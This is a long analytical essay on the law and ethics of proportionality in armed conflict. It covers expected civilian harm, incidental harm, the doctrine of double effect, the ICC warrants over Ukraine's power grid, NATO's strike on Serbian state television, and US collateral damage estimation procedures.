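Whether the expected civilian deaths from either bomb are excessive depends on the military value of the depot. Let V be the largest number of civilian deaths that would not be excessive if the strike were certain to destroy the depot. With an 80% chance of success, at most 0.8 × V expected deaths are acceptable. Option A has 3 expected deaths, so it is acceptable if V is at least 3.75. Option B has a 90% chance of success and 12 expected deaths, so it is acceptable if V is at least 13.3.

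| Value of V | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.75 | Excessive | Excessive |
| From 3.75 to 13.3 | Not excessive | Excessive |
| 13.3 or more | Not excessive | Not excessive |

The calculation shows that nobody who uses this method can approve the large bomb and reject the small one, but it does not determine V. An officer might set V high if the depot holds rockets that the enemy will fire at a city tonight, and low if the rockets are obsolete and have no launchers. Two reasonable officers working from the same intelligence might still choose different values.

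Even if V is 50 and neither bomb is excessive, the large bomb may be unlawful, because the duty to take precautions still requires the commander to use the less harmful method if feasible. Many States define "feasible" to include military considerations, so the commander could argue that the extra ten points of success matter, but by the same arithmetic they are worth nine extra deaths only if V is at least 90. The commander could also drop the small bomb and return with another if it fails. If the second raid had the same odds, this plan would have a 96% chance of success and cause 3.6 expected deaths, which is better than the large bomb on both counts. The large bomb makes sense only if there will be no second chance, perhaps because the enemy would move the rockets after the first raid.

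Multiplying deaths by their probability is only one way to read "expected", and the treaty does not mention it. A planner might use the most likely outcome, which is no deaths for the small bomb and 20 for the large one. A cautious planner might use the worst outcome, which is 10 deaths for the small bomb and 20 for the large one. The small bomb does better on every reading, but in other cases the readings can differ widely. A strike with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people has an average of 10 deaths and a most likely outcome of none, but few commanders would accept its worst outcome of 1,000 deaths.

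The Gotovina prosecutors came closest to multiplying harm by its likelihood, but they did not say that halving the likelihood should halve the weight. Gillard also holds that less likely harm deserves less weight, but denies that either civilian harm or military advantage can be assessed with mathematical precision. The inputs are often uncertain too. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how Israeli officers in Gaza estimated the number of people in a building from the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. Because this estimate relies on an average, it can be badly wrong for a house where several families have gathered.

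### Delayed harm and human shields

The rule covers only civilian deaths, injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Gillard includes disease under injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though planners can rarely measure it. Forcing people from their homes does not count as a separate harm, but planners should give more weight to destroying a house than to destroying a shop because the family will have nowhere to live.

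The treaty requires the military advantage to be "direct" but does not require this of the civilian harm. Suppose an air force destroys a power station. The pumps at the waterworks stop, people drink from the river, and some die of disease weeks later. On Gillard's account, these deaths count if they would not have happened without the attack and if an attacker could reasonably have foreseen each step. Delay and a long chain of causes matter, on this account, only because they make the harm less likely. The experts who wrote a manual on air and missile warfare could not decide how far such knock-on effects count, and some lawyers would exclude "remote" harm. Gillard's position is closer to the treaty's text, which contains no such limit, and nobody has explained how to determine when harm is too remote to count.

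Attackers cannot easily discount delayed harm by promising to repair the damage. Gillard would let them consider repairs they can reasonably foresee but would usually give them little weight, because war is unpredictable. She finds it perverse to justify more harm on the grounds that aid agencies will relieve it.

Harm is more complicated to assess when other people contribute to it. If an attack damages a country's waterworks and sanctions prevent it from buying spare parts, the resulting illness still counts, because it follows from the physical damage. If the enemy shoots prisoners in revenge for the attack, Gillard excludes those deaths, because the attack's physical effects did not cause them.

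Gillard's test also covers forced human shields. If enemy soldiers lock the residents inside the apartment block to protect the depot, the residents' deaths still count as incidental harm, because the bomb would kill them even though the enemy put them in danger. Giving their deaths less weight would penalize the residents for their captors' crime.

Lawyers disagree more about voluntary shields, who choose to stand near a target to protect it. Some argue that volunteers take a direct part in the fighting and lose their protection, so planners can leave their deaths out of the weighing. Others reply that people on the roof of a depot do not physically stop a bomb, but only make the attacker reluctant to drop it. On this view they keep their protection, unlike a crowd that blocks a road in front of advancing tanks. The second view is more convincing for air attacks and easier to apply, since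 a pilot can seldom tell who came willingly and small children cannot meaningfully volunteer.

### What makes harm incidental

Planners weigh civilian harm against military advantage only if the harm is "incidental". In *Incidentality of the civilian harm in international humanitarian law*, Daniele (2024) argues that lawyers should interpret the word strictly and treat it as the dividing line between distinction and proportionality. His main example is an attack on a tower block full of civilians because an enemy unit is in the basement. He argues in *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part I* (2026) that such an attack treats the residents as an extension of the target. If so, the attack would breach the rule of distinction, and no military advantage could justify it.

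Sari replied that harm of any size can be incidental, provided that the attacker aims at a military objective and does not desire the harm. The harm also need not come after the damage to the target. A missile may set off a second explosion that injures a passer-by, kill a civilian passenger in a military truck at the same instant as the driver, or kill a bystander within the blast radius. Gunners who are still finding their range may miss the target and hit only a house. Sari treats all four as incidental harm, because otherwise armies could hardly use explosives near civilians.

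Daniele and Sari each conceded a point in 2026. Daniele had drawn an analogy with the ban on area bombardment, which applies to towns and places with "a similar concentration" of civilians. He now accepts that the phrase concerns cities, towns and villages, and does not compare the number of civilians with the number of military targets. In *What We Are Really Arguing About*, Sari (2026) withdrew his description of incidental harm as "fortuitous" because planners have to calculate it in advance.

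Daniele and Sari still disagree about desire. In *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part II*, Daniele (2026) objects that any attacker can claim not to have desired the deaths. He points out that the Galić judges were willing to infer from some apparently disproportionate attacks that civilians were the real object. He argues that if the civilian harm is vast and the target trivial, the target is a pretext. Sari accepts that the scale of the harm can be evidence of the attacker's aim. But he says courts should judge desire by objective signs, especially whether the attacker took precautions, since an attacker who did nothing to spare the residents can hardly claim not to have wanted their deaths.

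Sari's reading of the treaty is better. It compares harm with advantage and sets no separate limit on the amount of harm, and Daniele does not say where such a limit would lie. In practice the two would often agree, since Sari thinks that levelling a tower full of residents to kill a handful of fighters would almost certainly be unlawful. They would disagree if the enemy's supreme command were in the basement and only a bomb that destroyed the tower could reach it. Sari would still weigh the residents' deaths against the advantage, whereas Daniele would probably forbid the attack outright.

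Sari and Daniele also disagree about the tower itself. Sari argues that when fighters use one flat, the whole building can become a military objective, because the flat cannot stand without it. Damage to the structure would then not count as civilian harm, though harm to the residents still would. Daniele thinks levelling such a building is much like carpet bombing a neighbourhood, except that the homes are stacked vertically. Daniele's objection has more force, because Sari's approach means that the loss of hundreds of people's homes could go uncounted because fighters used a single flat.

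### The crime of disproportionate attack

Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it "will cause" civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The crime also covers widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The words "clearly" and "overall" are not in the Protocol's rule. "Clearly" protects commanders whose judgement was wrong but arguable, and "overall" makes it easier for them to rely on advantages beyond the immediate target. Gillard warns against using the Statute's narrower wording to interpret the rule for States.

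Under a footnote to the *Elements of Crimes*, the accused must have made the value judgement personally. The commander must therefore have known how many people would die and recognised that the number was clearly excessive. Judges must evaluate that judgement against the information the commander had. This gives them some basis for dealing with a commander who places almost no value on civilian lives, but the footnote does not cover one who never considered whether the deaths would be excessive.

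In the Lubanga case, the Court's appeals judges took awareness that a result "will occur" to mean virtual certainty. If knowing that an attack "will cause" harm also requires virtual certainty, the commander attacking the depot could not be guilty over the residents' deaths with either bomb, since the chances of killing them are 30% and 60%. That would be so even if the apartment block held a thousand people. The strike might well break the Protocol's rule, but only the State would be responsible.

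### The warrants over Ukraine's power grid

In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, former commanders of Russia's long-range aviation and Black Sea Fleet respectively. They were the Court's first warrants over attacks on electrical infrastructure, according to Courthouse News. ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), a press release, announced two more that June, for the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. The June warrants concern missile strikes on power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. JURIST's *ICC issues arrest warrants for top Russia defense officials* (2024) lists the war crimes as attacking civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm. The judges also included a charge of crimes against humanity.

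A strike on a single target normally cannot be both the war crime of attacking civilian objects and the war crime of causing excessive incidental harm, because harm is incidental only if the attacker aimed at a military objective. The judges used both crimes because the targets differed. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes in the March warrants were directed at civilian objects. For any installations that "may have qualified as military objectives", they found that the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. Opinio Juris' *Justice for Victims of Missile Attacks in Ukraine* (2024) notes this distinction.

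Arab News' *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia’s Shoigu and Gerasimov* reports that Russia has repeatedly called Ukraine's energy infrastructure a legitimate military target and denies targeting civilians. Some installations may be legitimate targets, such as a substation that supplies an arms factory, but that defence answers only the first charge. Destroying a lawful target can still be unlawful, for example if the attacker cuts power in January knowing that hospitals and waterworks depend on the substation. The second charge depends heavily on delayed harm, so Gillard's argument that such harm counts would matter a great deal at trial.

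The warrants do not prove that the harm was excessive. They require only "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than a conviction requires. The public version of the March warrant also did not list the individual attacks, so outsiders cannot check the weighing for each strike. In October 2026, a UN inquiry found that Russia's attacks on energy infrastructure also amounted to war crimes (Pieder, 2026, *Russia's assault on Ukraine's energy grid is a war crime, UN says*). According to Pieder, Russia used winter as a weapon to inflict suffering. If that was the purpose of the attacks, the suffering was not incidental harm to be weighed against military advantage.

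### Whether experts agree

The reasonable commander is a useful standard only if reasonable commanders would reach roughly similar answers. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this by giving scholars of law and ethics, military officers and members of the public two wartime scenarios and asking how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. The sample was 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 American citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

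The researchers assessed whether people in the same group gave similar answers, whether their answers changed with the relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias. Officers and scholars understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract and, unlike the public, did well at adjusting their answers to the relevant facts. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on an answer. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, and the level of agreement among Americans differed considerably from that among non-Americans.

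Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that they had hoped experts would help them find the "coefficient" that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths, but the experts could not. Without that coefficient, V in the depot calculation cannot be calculated.

The study is good evidence that legal or military training does not produce a shared exchange rate, but weaker evidence that commanders would disagree about most strikes, because people with different limits can reach the same verdict. An officer who sets V at 5 and another who sets it at 12 would both allow the small bomb and forbid the large one. They would disagree only about strikes that fell between their limits, and two written scenarios cannot show how common those strikes are in real operations.

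Researchers have drawn different lessons from the result. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. That approach would help identify a commander indifferent to civilian lives, but a conscientious commander would still not know whether 12 expected deaths were too many.

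Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, proposes focusing on what armed forces do before they decide to attack and how they investigate afterwards. This is more practical because an investigator doesn't have to settle the military value of a target, such as a depot, to establish whether a planner checked an apartment block for civilians or considered a smaller bomb.

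## Whether the rules rest on intention

The law treats incidental harm to civilians differently from attacks on them, and the usual moral explanation is that governments turned the doctrine of double effect into law. Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, describes this as the predominant justification for proportionality, especially among lawyers. Ohlin thinks the law follows the doctrine and that the doctrine is correct. Adil Haque, whom Trumbull quotes, wrote in 2007 that the doctrine "occupies an important place" in the law of war, which someone could accept while still rejecting the doctrine itself.

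Philosophers usually explain the doctrine with two pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that 100 civilian workers will die. The other bombs 100 civilians so that their frightened government will surrender. Only the second pilot uses the deaths as a means, so the doctrine rules out his attack whatever good it might do. The first pilot's attack is permissible if the good outweighs the harm. These two conditions closely resemble distinction and proportionality, and Lazar (2017), a philosopher, defines the two principles exactly this way.

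Double effect matches the proportionality rule imperfectly, because the doctrine weighs harm against good, whereas the law weighs it against military advantage. Trumbull points out that an aggressor's military advantage is not a good at all. Even among just wars, preventing a genocide would justify more harm than recovering a strip of land, but the law treats them alike. It does so for a practical reason. A committee that advised the ICTY prosecutor in 2000 observed that the law would hardly reduce suffering if the "good" side could violate it at will. Double effect can therefore explain the proportionality rule only when combined with an argument about reciprocity.

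### Would the attack lose its point?

First Things' *Collateral Damage* quotes a test of intention proposed by the theologian Oliver O'Donovan. If, by luck, the predicted harm to civilians had not happened, "would the point of the attack have been frustrated?" If so, the attacker intended the harm. If not, the harm was a side effect.

If every resident of the apartment block were away at a wedding, either bomb could still destroy the rockets, so the deaths the commander foresees are a side effect. But if he bombed the block to frighten nearby villagers into leaving, an empty block would ruin his plan. The test depends on whether the plan would still work without the deaths, so researchers can devise formal versions for machines. A commander whose plan needs the deaths fails the test even if he regrets them.

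Asking whether an attack would still have a point if the civilians escaped works less well when the attacker has two aims. Suppose the commander wants to destroy the rockets and also wants the residents dead. The raid would still have a point if the residents escaped, so he seems to pass the test. Asking whether *any* of his aims would fail if they escaped fixes this, but only for someone who already knows his aims.

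The test also misses attackers who use civilians without needing to hurt them. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, imagines a pilot who cannot see a hidden weapons store and whose guidance system finds it by tracking nearby civilians, perhaps by their body heat. The raid would succeed even if all the civilians survived, but the pilot still uses them to aim.

O'Donovan's test gives an uncertain result even for his own example, Hiroshima. He asks whether the attack would have lost its point if the citizens had fled. Trumbull quotes the pilot, Paul Tibbets, who said he hoped to prove to the Japanese "the futility in continuing to fight" against such weapons. Destroying an empty city might have proved that too. If so, the deaths of at least 70,000 people would count as collateral damage under the test, which is an implausible result for a bomb dropped on a city.

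### Repairing the doctrine

Jonathan Bennett argued that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. The plan would work just as well if they were hiding unharmed in deep shelters, so strictly speaking the bomber does not intend their deaths. Delaney replies that the bomber has chosen to create the appearance of death by killing people, so killing is his means. But Mark Johnston devised a case to which this reply does not apply. An enemy in a sealed fortress watches screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The deaths themselves play no part in persuading him. If the attacker does not intend those deaths, the doctrine of double effect forbids very little.

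Delaney answers Johnston by developing Philippa Foot's idea of closeness. Some effects, such as exploding a nuclear weapon over a city and killing the people in it, are so closely connected that a rational person cannot intend one without intending the other. He adds that intending something does not require wanting it, which counts against Sari's suggestion that civilian harm is incidental if the attacker does not want it. Delaney admits that closeness is vague, and he warns against deciding first which attacks are wrong and then classifying the intentions to fit.

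Closeness also makes rather a lot of deaths count as intended. Delaney thinks that bombing a weapons store directly beneath a school is arguably no better than terror bombing, and that a soldier who shoots a terrorist through a hostage intends to kill the hostage. The first judgement would support Daniele's view of the tower block with fighters in its basement. Neither judgement fits the law as most lawyers read it, since most lawyers treat the deaths of forced human shields as incidental harm. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that closeness would also undermine Aquinas's account of self-defence. If killing someone is too close to making them look dead for the death to be unintended, it is presumably also too close to stopping someone with a flame-thrower.

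Warren Quinn's solution, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), was to stop requiring that the attacker intend harm. His doctrine counts against any choice to affect people deliberately in a way that will harm them. Such a choice treats the victims as available for the agent's purposes. The terror bomber certainly intends his bombs to strike the civilians, so the doctrine counts against his choice.

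McMahan thinks Quinn's version is the most promising but finds it too broad. A court official who summons a juror deliberately affects her and restricts her liberty, and nobody objects. Quinn therefore limited his principle to acts that would violate a right regardless of intention. McMahan replies that intention can matter by itself. He gives the example of a nephew who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him. The request violates no right, since it would be innocent without that hope, but the hope makes it much worse.

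On McMahan's version, acting on people is open to a special objection when the agent believes that the intended effect is itself harmful, or is enough to cause serious harm or make it highly probable. Consent, duty or guilt can cancel the objection. The commander who bombs the depot needs nothing to happen to the residents, so the objection does not apply, even if the enemy has locked them in as shields. It does apply if his bomb steers towards their body heat, because he then intends the bomb to reach them. This is a better result than O'Donovan's test or closeness gives.

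### What the attacker aimed at

Lawyers can avoid most of this argument because article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians the *object of attack*. A court has to decide what the attacker aimed at, but not whether he needed anyone to die. Johnston's attacker aims nuclear weapons at places full of civilians, which is enough to break the rule. Bennett's bomber could not defend himself by saying he only needed the civilians to seem dead, especially at the International Criminal Court, where the crime does not require any injury.

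The closeness problem also arises when lawyers classify the target. Once an object counts as a military objective, the deaths of civilians inside it normally count as incidental harm, so an attacker can make those deaths incidental by redescribing the target rather than the intention. Trumbull recounts that British strategists defended the bombing of industrial centres, including working-class housing, by arguing that industry contributed to the enemy's war effort. The committee that advised the ICTY prosecutor found it difficult to describe the firebombing of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo as anything but an attempt to kill, terrorize or demoralize civilians.

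The hardest targets to classify are dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the armed forces. The committee said everyone agrees on how to classify a munitions factory or an empty church, but opinions differ about communications, transport and some industrial plants.

In 1956 the Red Cross proposed a list of military objectives that included plants producing electricity "mainly for military consumption". The definition in article 52 of Additional Protocol I does not contain the word "mainly", so a grid that supplies a few radar stations and a million homes might qualify. Suppose a planner cuts the power to disable the radar, and also hopes that cold, dark homes will turn people against their government. Under double effect, the second aim is objectionable because it uses civilian suffering as a means. Under article 52, the grid may still be a lawful target because its status depends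 on its contribution to military action. The suffering then counts as harm in the proportionality calculation, although the planner regards it as a benefit.

W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, criticised the Protocol's definition for neglecting industries that sustain a war economically, such as export industries. Revenue from an oil terminal may pay for an army's shells even if the terminal supplies none of the army's fuel. But almost any profitable business pays taxes, so a rule that counted money as a contribution to military action would protect very little. Other critics thought the definition too permissive. They argued that the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had hit lawful targets but done excessive long-term damage to infrastructure that Iraqi civilians relied on. Françoise Hampson suggested that, if the evidence bore this out, the definition itself should take account of the cumulative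 effect on civilians.

Broadcasters can be military objectives if they carry military communications. The committee added that a station may also be one if it incites crimes, as a radio station did during the Rwandan genocide, but not if it only spreads propaganda for the war. The committee then made this distinction less clear by suggesting that media might qualify if they were the "nerve system" that kept a warmonger in power.

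### The strike on Serbian state television

In the early hours of 23 April 1999, NATO missiles hit the central Belgrade studio of RTS, the Serbian state broadcaster. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop the government's repression in Kosovo. The committee estimated that between 10 and 17 people died, and CBS News reports 16 civilian deaths. NATO had intended to hit the building, so the argument was about what kind of target it was.

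NATO justified the attack on RTS by citing both its military use and its propaganda. Officials said that Yugoslavia's military and civilian communications were interconnected, that the studio building housed a large satellite dish, and that the military used RTS facilities as relay stations. On the same night NATO also hit radio relays and transformer stations, two of which supplied the air-defence system. Officials also spoke of dismantling a "propaganda machinery", and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, defended attacks on media that kept President Slobodan Milošević in power.

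The committee concluded that the strike was legally acceptable insofar as NATO aimed to disrupt the communications network. If stopping propaganda had been the only reason, some experts might well have questioned the strike's legality. The committee judged silencing propaganda to be "an incidental (albeit complementary) aim". But it defined the primary aim as both disabling military command and destroying the apparatus that kept Milošević in power. The second part is political, and much of it is hard to distinguish from silencing propaganda.

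NATO's statement of 8 April is strong evidence against the committee's ranking. NATO said it would target the television studios unless they broadcast six hours of Western news a day, and that with this airtime Milošević's television "could be an acceptable instrument of public information". O'Donovan's test works well here if applied to the building instead of the deaths. Had Milošević accepted, the satellite dish and the relay links would still have been there. If NATO would then have spared the studio, the main aim of the strike was to stop the propaganda. The simultaneous attacks on relays and transformers support the committee's view, so both aims were probably real, but the committee did not show which was the main one.

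The committee arguably did not need to decide why NATO bombed the studio. Under article 52, a studio that carried significant military communications could be a lawful target even if NATO bombed it mainly to silence it, and a military motive would not make a studio without such communications a lawful target. The more useful questions were how many military communications passed through the building and how much its loss would weaken the Yugoslav forces. The committee answered them largely by quoting NATO's public statements. According to CBS News, it did not interview the people who directed or carried out the bombing.

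The committee's treatment of proportionality was also weak. RTS was reportedly back on air within hours, and General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said his forces had known that the station had other ways to broadcast. The committee called the casualties "unfortunately high" but not clearly disproportionate, and treated the strike as part of an attack on the whole command network. It therefore credited the strike with a share of the network's military value. Gillard's principle of equal scope would also require adding up the civilians killed across that network, but the committee did not do this.

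NATO's precautions were also in doubt. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that they had given no specific warning because a warning would have endangered the pilots, although foreign journalists apparently knew to stay away. The committee recommended against an investigation, and according to Amnesty International the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted its advice in June 2000.

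### How much care soldiers owe

Someone who is indifferent to civilian deaths can satisfy the traditional doctrine, because it is easy not to intend them. Michael Walzer therefore argued that soldiers need a double intention: to achieve the good and to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Collateral Damage and the Principle of Due Care*, quotes his conclusion that "if saving civilian lives means risking soldiers' lives, the risk must be accepted", up to a limit. She adds that soldiers should accept greater burdens as harm to civilians becomes more likely.

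Article 57 of the Protocol reflects the first half of this demand by requiring feasible precautions, but it sets no standard for how much danger soldiers must accept. McMahan describes the dominant view in the just war tradition as requiring soldiers to accept more risk than they impose on civilians, up to a disputed threshold. During part of the Kosovo campaign, NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet. They bombed a refugee convoy, killing about 70 people. According to NATO, the convoy's tractors looked like military vehicles to the naked eye from that height. The committee thought a closer look might have helped, but found nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences. Walzer would probably have expected the pilots to fly lower.

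Sušnik (2020), in *Intentions, Collateral Damage and Indifference to Human Life*, objects that Walzer's extra condition does not affect whether an attack is permissible. If the only way to destroy a target endangers five civilians, a pilot's efforts to find a safer way affect only how much we should blame him, not whether the attack is permissible. This is right about a pilot who already knows that he has no alternative. In practice he can learn this only by looking, so the duty to look still protects civilians.

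Sušnik uses the same distinction to answer David Rodin, who argues that reckless killing in war can be as culpable as terrorism. Rodin gives the example of a motorist who drives across a crowded school yard to get a patient to hospital. The motorist meets the conditions of double effect but is still guilty of manslaughter if he kills a child. Sušnik replies that a high death toll does not prove recklessness, and that armies, unlike terrorist groups, have rules to protect civilians, so they are not indifferent to civilian lives. The first point is sound, but the second gives armies too much credit, because an army can have excellent rules and ignore them.

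### Whether intention affects what is permissible

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon reject the basis of double effect. As Trumbull recounts, Thomson thinks it absurd that a pilot should decide whether he may drop his bombs by examining his own intentions. Suppose two pilots receive orders to bomb the same factory near a school. One dreads killing the children and the other is secretly pleased. It would be strange to permit the mission to one and forbid it to the other. Scanlon holds that intentions bear on how we judge a person, not on what that person may do. Gould reports in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* that Scanlon also complains that nobody has satisfactorily explained why the difference between intending and foreseeing should matter morally.

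One reply, which Delaney considers plausible, judges kinds of act instead of individual pilots. On this view, bombing the factory is permissible if *someone* could justify it by a worthy end without intending anything forbidden as a means. The pleased pilot may then fly the mission, but nobody may bomb civilians to cause terror. McMahan's lightning case is a more direct reply, since the nephew's request seems wrong only because of what he hopes to achieve. Thomson could answer that the nephew is wicked but his request is harmless, though it is hard to accept that the request was harmless when the uncle has died.

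### Innocent bystanders

Trumbull objects that people lose their right not to be killed only by doing something morally relevant, and a child who lives near a depot has done nothing. Most philosophers think we may not kill an innocent bystander even to save our own lives, so he sees no reason why a military advantage should make it permissible. He concludes that soldiers may foreseeably harm only civilians who bear some responsibility for an unjust threat, and only in proportion to that responsibility.

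Trumbull also attacks the distinction between means and side effects. In his example, two airmen must bomb a factory beside a school, knowing that ten children will die, and another crew will do it if they refuse. One suggests first dropping a small bomb on the school, which would kill one child and make the other nine run to safety. The law forbids this without exception. Trumbull does not call it permissible either, but he thinks it better than killing all ten, even though it uses the child's death as a means.

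If Trumbull is right, almost any air raid near homes is wrong, since children live in most homes. He accepts that some lawful attacks are immoral but would keep the proportionality rule. If States had to avoid all incidental harm, he argues, they would start to classify more civilians as legitimate targets, as they did in the world wars. This is a prediction, but he supports it with some evidence of the danger, an experiment in which Americans considered a missile strike on Taliban leaders that would also kill 40 civilians upstairs. They were more willing to approve the strike if the civilians were Afghans, partly because they assumed, contrary to what they had been told, that the Afghans were helping the enemy. Soldiers who had to judge whether civilians were innocent might make the same mistake.

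### What each view explains

| View | What it explains in the law | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional double effect | The absolute ban on attacking civilians, alongside tolerance of some foreseen deaths | Equal rules for aggressors and defenders |
| Walzer | The duty to take precautions | Why the law sets no level of risk that soldiers must accept |
| Delaney | Why a city's inhabitants are the object of a nuclear attack on it | Why the deaths of human shields can be incidental |
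| Quinn and McMahan | Why terror bombing is forbidden even if the bomber does not need anyone to die | Why soldiers are lawful targets even when they have done no wrong |
| Thomson and Scanlon | Why precautions and proportionality depend on facts and reasonable expectations | The ban on violence whose primary purpose is terror |
| Sušnik | Why criminal law grades guilt by state of mind | How much harm is excessive |
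| Trumbull | Why the law protects civilians without asking whether they are innocent | Any moral right to kill the innocent residents, which he denies |

No single view explains both main rules. Thomson's and Scanlon's views come closest to explaining the duties of States, but double effect better fits the crime of attacking civilians, because that crime depends on what the accused meant to attack.

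## How armed forces estimate civilian harm before a strike

When an armed force plans a strike in advance, its staff write down what the target is, why they want to hit it and how many civilians they expect to hurt. These records are some of the best evidence of what an attacker meant to hit. The American procedure is the easiest to study because the Pentagon has released several of its manuals.

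Armed forces use such procedures to carry out most of the duties in article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) divides into seven. The broadest is the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. The article's text, which Quéguiner reviews in a Red Cross journal, applies this duty to all military operations, so it begins before anyone has chosen a target. The other six duties are more specific and include verifying the target and choosing weapons that limit harm.

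How much can feasibly be done to verify targets and limit harm depends on the attacker's rank. A pilot cannot order new satellite photographs of a town, but a regional command can. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, quotes commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information can reach the highest levels of command.

### From nomination to approval

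Suppose an American analyst nominates the rocket depot as a target. US targeting doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), requires a target to serve the objectives the commander has already set for the campaign. The first record of the attack's purpose is therefore a link between the depot and one of those objectives, such as stopping rocket fire.

Analysts then open an electronic target folder for intelligence, plans and legal information about the depot. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, this is where they show that a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store. The folder may also contain evidence of other motives, because the doctrine lets analysts consider a target's political and psychological importance as well as its military importance when they rate it.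 If much of the folder on a television studio were about the station's influence on public opinion, that would suggest the attacker wanted to silence it.

Before the depot goes on a target list, a board or similar body must confirm that attacking it would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own instructions on when it may fire. Intelligence agencies may also review, or "vet", a target that planners could easily have misidentified. Vetting is optional, because checking every target would overload the agencies, and the commander can proceed despite their doubts. But overruling a warning would be evidence, in a later investigation, that the commander knew of the risk.

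Each regional command also keeps a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. If a clinic is on the list, somebody in the command knew about it, but its absence proves little about intention, since it may have opened after the last update. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set a limit of 90 days on the age of images, or 180 if nothing seemed to have changed. The 2015 version lets analysts use images older than 90 days if they tell the commander about the added risk.

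After analysts have estimated the civilian harm, military lawyers advise on the strike and a commander decides. The analysts must explain their assumptions to the commander and save them in the target folder, so the record links the decision to a casualty figure. Investigators from the same armed forces can check the record later if they have access to the databases. Outsiders usually cannot, because the folders are classified, and a foreign court would normally need the State's cooperation to see them.

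Estimates for urgent strikes are the least documented. Aircrew, forward observers or ground controllers may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded form of the method and say that someone should document the estimate.

### Five levels of analysis

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) bases the estimate on five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon? Could a different weapon or method spare them? If not, how many casualties will there be? Would the harm be excessive, or does a higher commander need to decide?

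None of the questions covers whether to warn the residents or whether striking another target would offer the same advantage with less harm to civilians. Planners have to carry out those duties elsewhere.

Analysts answer the middle questions by drawing a circle around the target. Its radius allows for the weapon's effects and its inaccuracy. If nothing protected lies inside, they rate the risk "low" and stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, which usually means a smaller circle and tighter restrictions on the attack.

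| Level | What the analyst considers | Restrictions if the result is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The widest radius for American conventional weapons | None |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuse | That weapon and fuse |
| 4 | How well nearby buildings would withstand the blast | Usually a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target |
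| 5 | How many people are in the affected buildings | The chosen weapon, and sometimes the time of day |

A "low" result still allows for some danger. At the first three levels, it means that a person standing unprotected just outside the circle has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, which assumes that civilians are indoors, it means less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings.

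At level 5, analysts multiply three numbers for each building: the affected floor area in thousands of square feet, the number of people per thousand square feet, and a casualty factor. The factor is 1 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius and usually 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

Suppose the apartment block near the depot measures 100 by 80 feet and has five floors, giving it 40,000 square feet of floor space. The small bomb's outer circle covers a fifth of this, or 8,000 square feet. The population densities below are invented, because each command compiles its own.

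- At night, with 5 people per thousand square feet: 8 × 5 × 0.25 = 10 casualties.
- By day, with 2 people per thousand square feet: 8 × 2 × 0.25 = 4 casualties.

If local commanders could approve strikes with up to five expected casualties, the analyst would mark this one "Day attack only". Using the small bomb at night might spare people on the street, but on these figures it would endanger more people in bed.

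The casualty factor makes the result sensitive to small changes. If the inner half of the radius just touched the block, the night estimate would jump from 10 to about 40. A planner could bring it back down by moving the aim point a few feet. The worksheet would not show whether this was a sensible precaution or a way of getting under an approval limit.

The result is a single figure for dead and injured together, with no probability attached. A commander therefore cannot learn from it that a bomb has, for example, a 30% chance of killing ten people. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present the figure as a precise casualty count.

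### What the estimate leaves out

The method does not count passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and people in cars. It assumes that weapons work properly. It also excludes secondary explosions, which might be the main danger in a strike on a depot full of rockets. It does not count delayed harm, such as disease after a power station stops working, except in special studies of hazards such as floods and chemical releases.

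In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul, Iraq, set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, killing more than 100 civilians, according to Defense Daily. The officer who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

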